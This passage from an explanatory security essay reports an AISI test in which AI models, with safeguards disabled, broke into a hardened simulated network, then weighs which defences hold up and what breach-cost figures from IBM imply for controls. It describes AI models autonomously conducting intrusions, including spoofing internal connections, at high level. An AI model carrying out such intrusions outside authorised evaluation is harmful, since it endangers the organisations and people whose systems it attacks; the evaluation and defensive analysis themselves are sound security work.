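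OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardened cyber range, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. A specialist charging $100 an hour would cost about $1,500 for 15 hours of work, and might need much longer.

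Several conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and a Windows feature that protects credentials was off. A misconfigured router also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. However, the institute thinks that larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. His advice was mostly familiar, such as taking unnecessary services off the internet and isolating compromised systems, but he said organisations should deal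 with flaws within hours instead of days. This shorter deadline makes it even more important for dependency cooldowns to exempt security fixes.

The test weakens the claim most where "sophisticated" refers to the attacker. If a criminal can buy for a few hundred dollars an attack that once took a well-funded team, organisations can no longer assume that only states will attack them that way. Mathematical attacks have changed less. AI can do the calculations and write the programs, but an attacker still needs the model's weights, a good substitute model or many queries, as well as a way to deliver the altered input.

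Some simple controls will last longer than others. Hiding a service at an obscure address works only until somebody looks for it, and AI agents can search continuously. Cancelled tokens and one-way data links will last longer because they work as well against skilled attackers as against unskilled ones.

### What the costs suggest

A convincing test of the claim would compare similar organisations that spent the same amount on different defences. The breach reports can't provide that comparison. IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, so its figures can show what made breaches expensive but not what prevented them.

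According to security company Cycode's summary of IBM's 2026 report, supply-chain compromise was the second most common way attackers got in, and organisations took an average of 258 days to find and contain it. Of the 30 factors IBM examined, having a partner or supplier involved added the most to the cost of a breach, at $227,250, which is less than 5% of the $4.99 million average. These figures are a reason to worry about suppliers, but they are not evidence that any particular supplier control works.

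The Drift breach came closer to a fair comparison because the same intruder tried valid tokens against companies with different defences. But the companies also differed in other ways, and one incident isn't enough to estimate a rate.

IBM puts the average cost of a breach at an energy organisation at $5.2 million. At that figure, a control that costs $10,000 a year roughly breaks even if it prevents one such breach every 520 years, and a control that costs $500,000 a year does so if it prevents one about every ten years. Cancelling unused tokens, pinning dependencies and restricting a vendor's connection mostly take staff time, so they are worthwhile even if they prevent very few breaches. Defending a model against crafted inputs can take much more work, and the record contains few attacks of that kind.

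The calculation is less reliable for a small utility, whose breach would probably cost less than IBM's average, so each control would have to prevent more breaches to be worth the money. It also leaves out harm to people, so a utility that could lose control of its pumps may sensibly pay for a data diode or a guarded control room even if the avoided breach costs would never cover the price.
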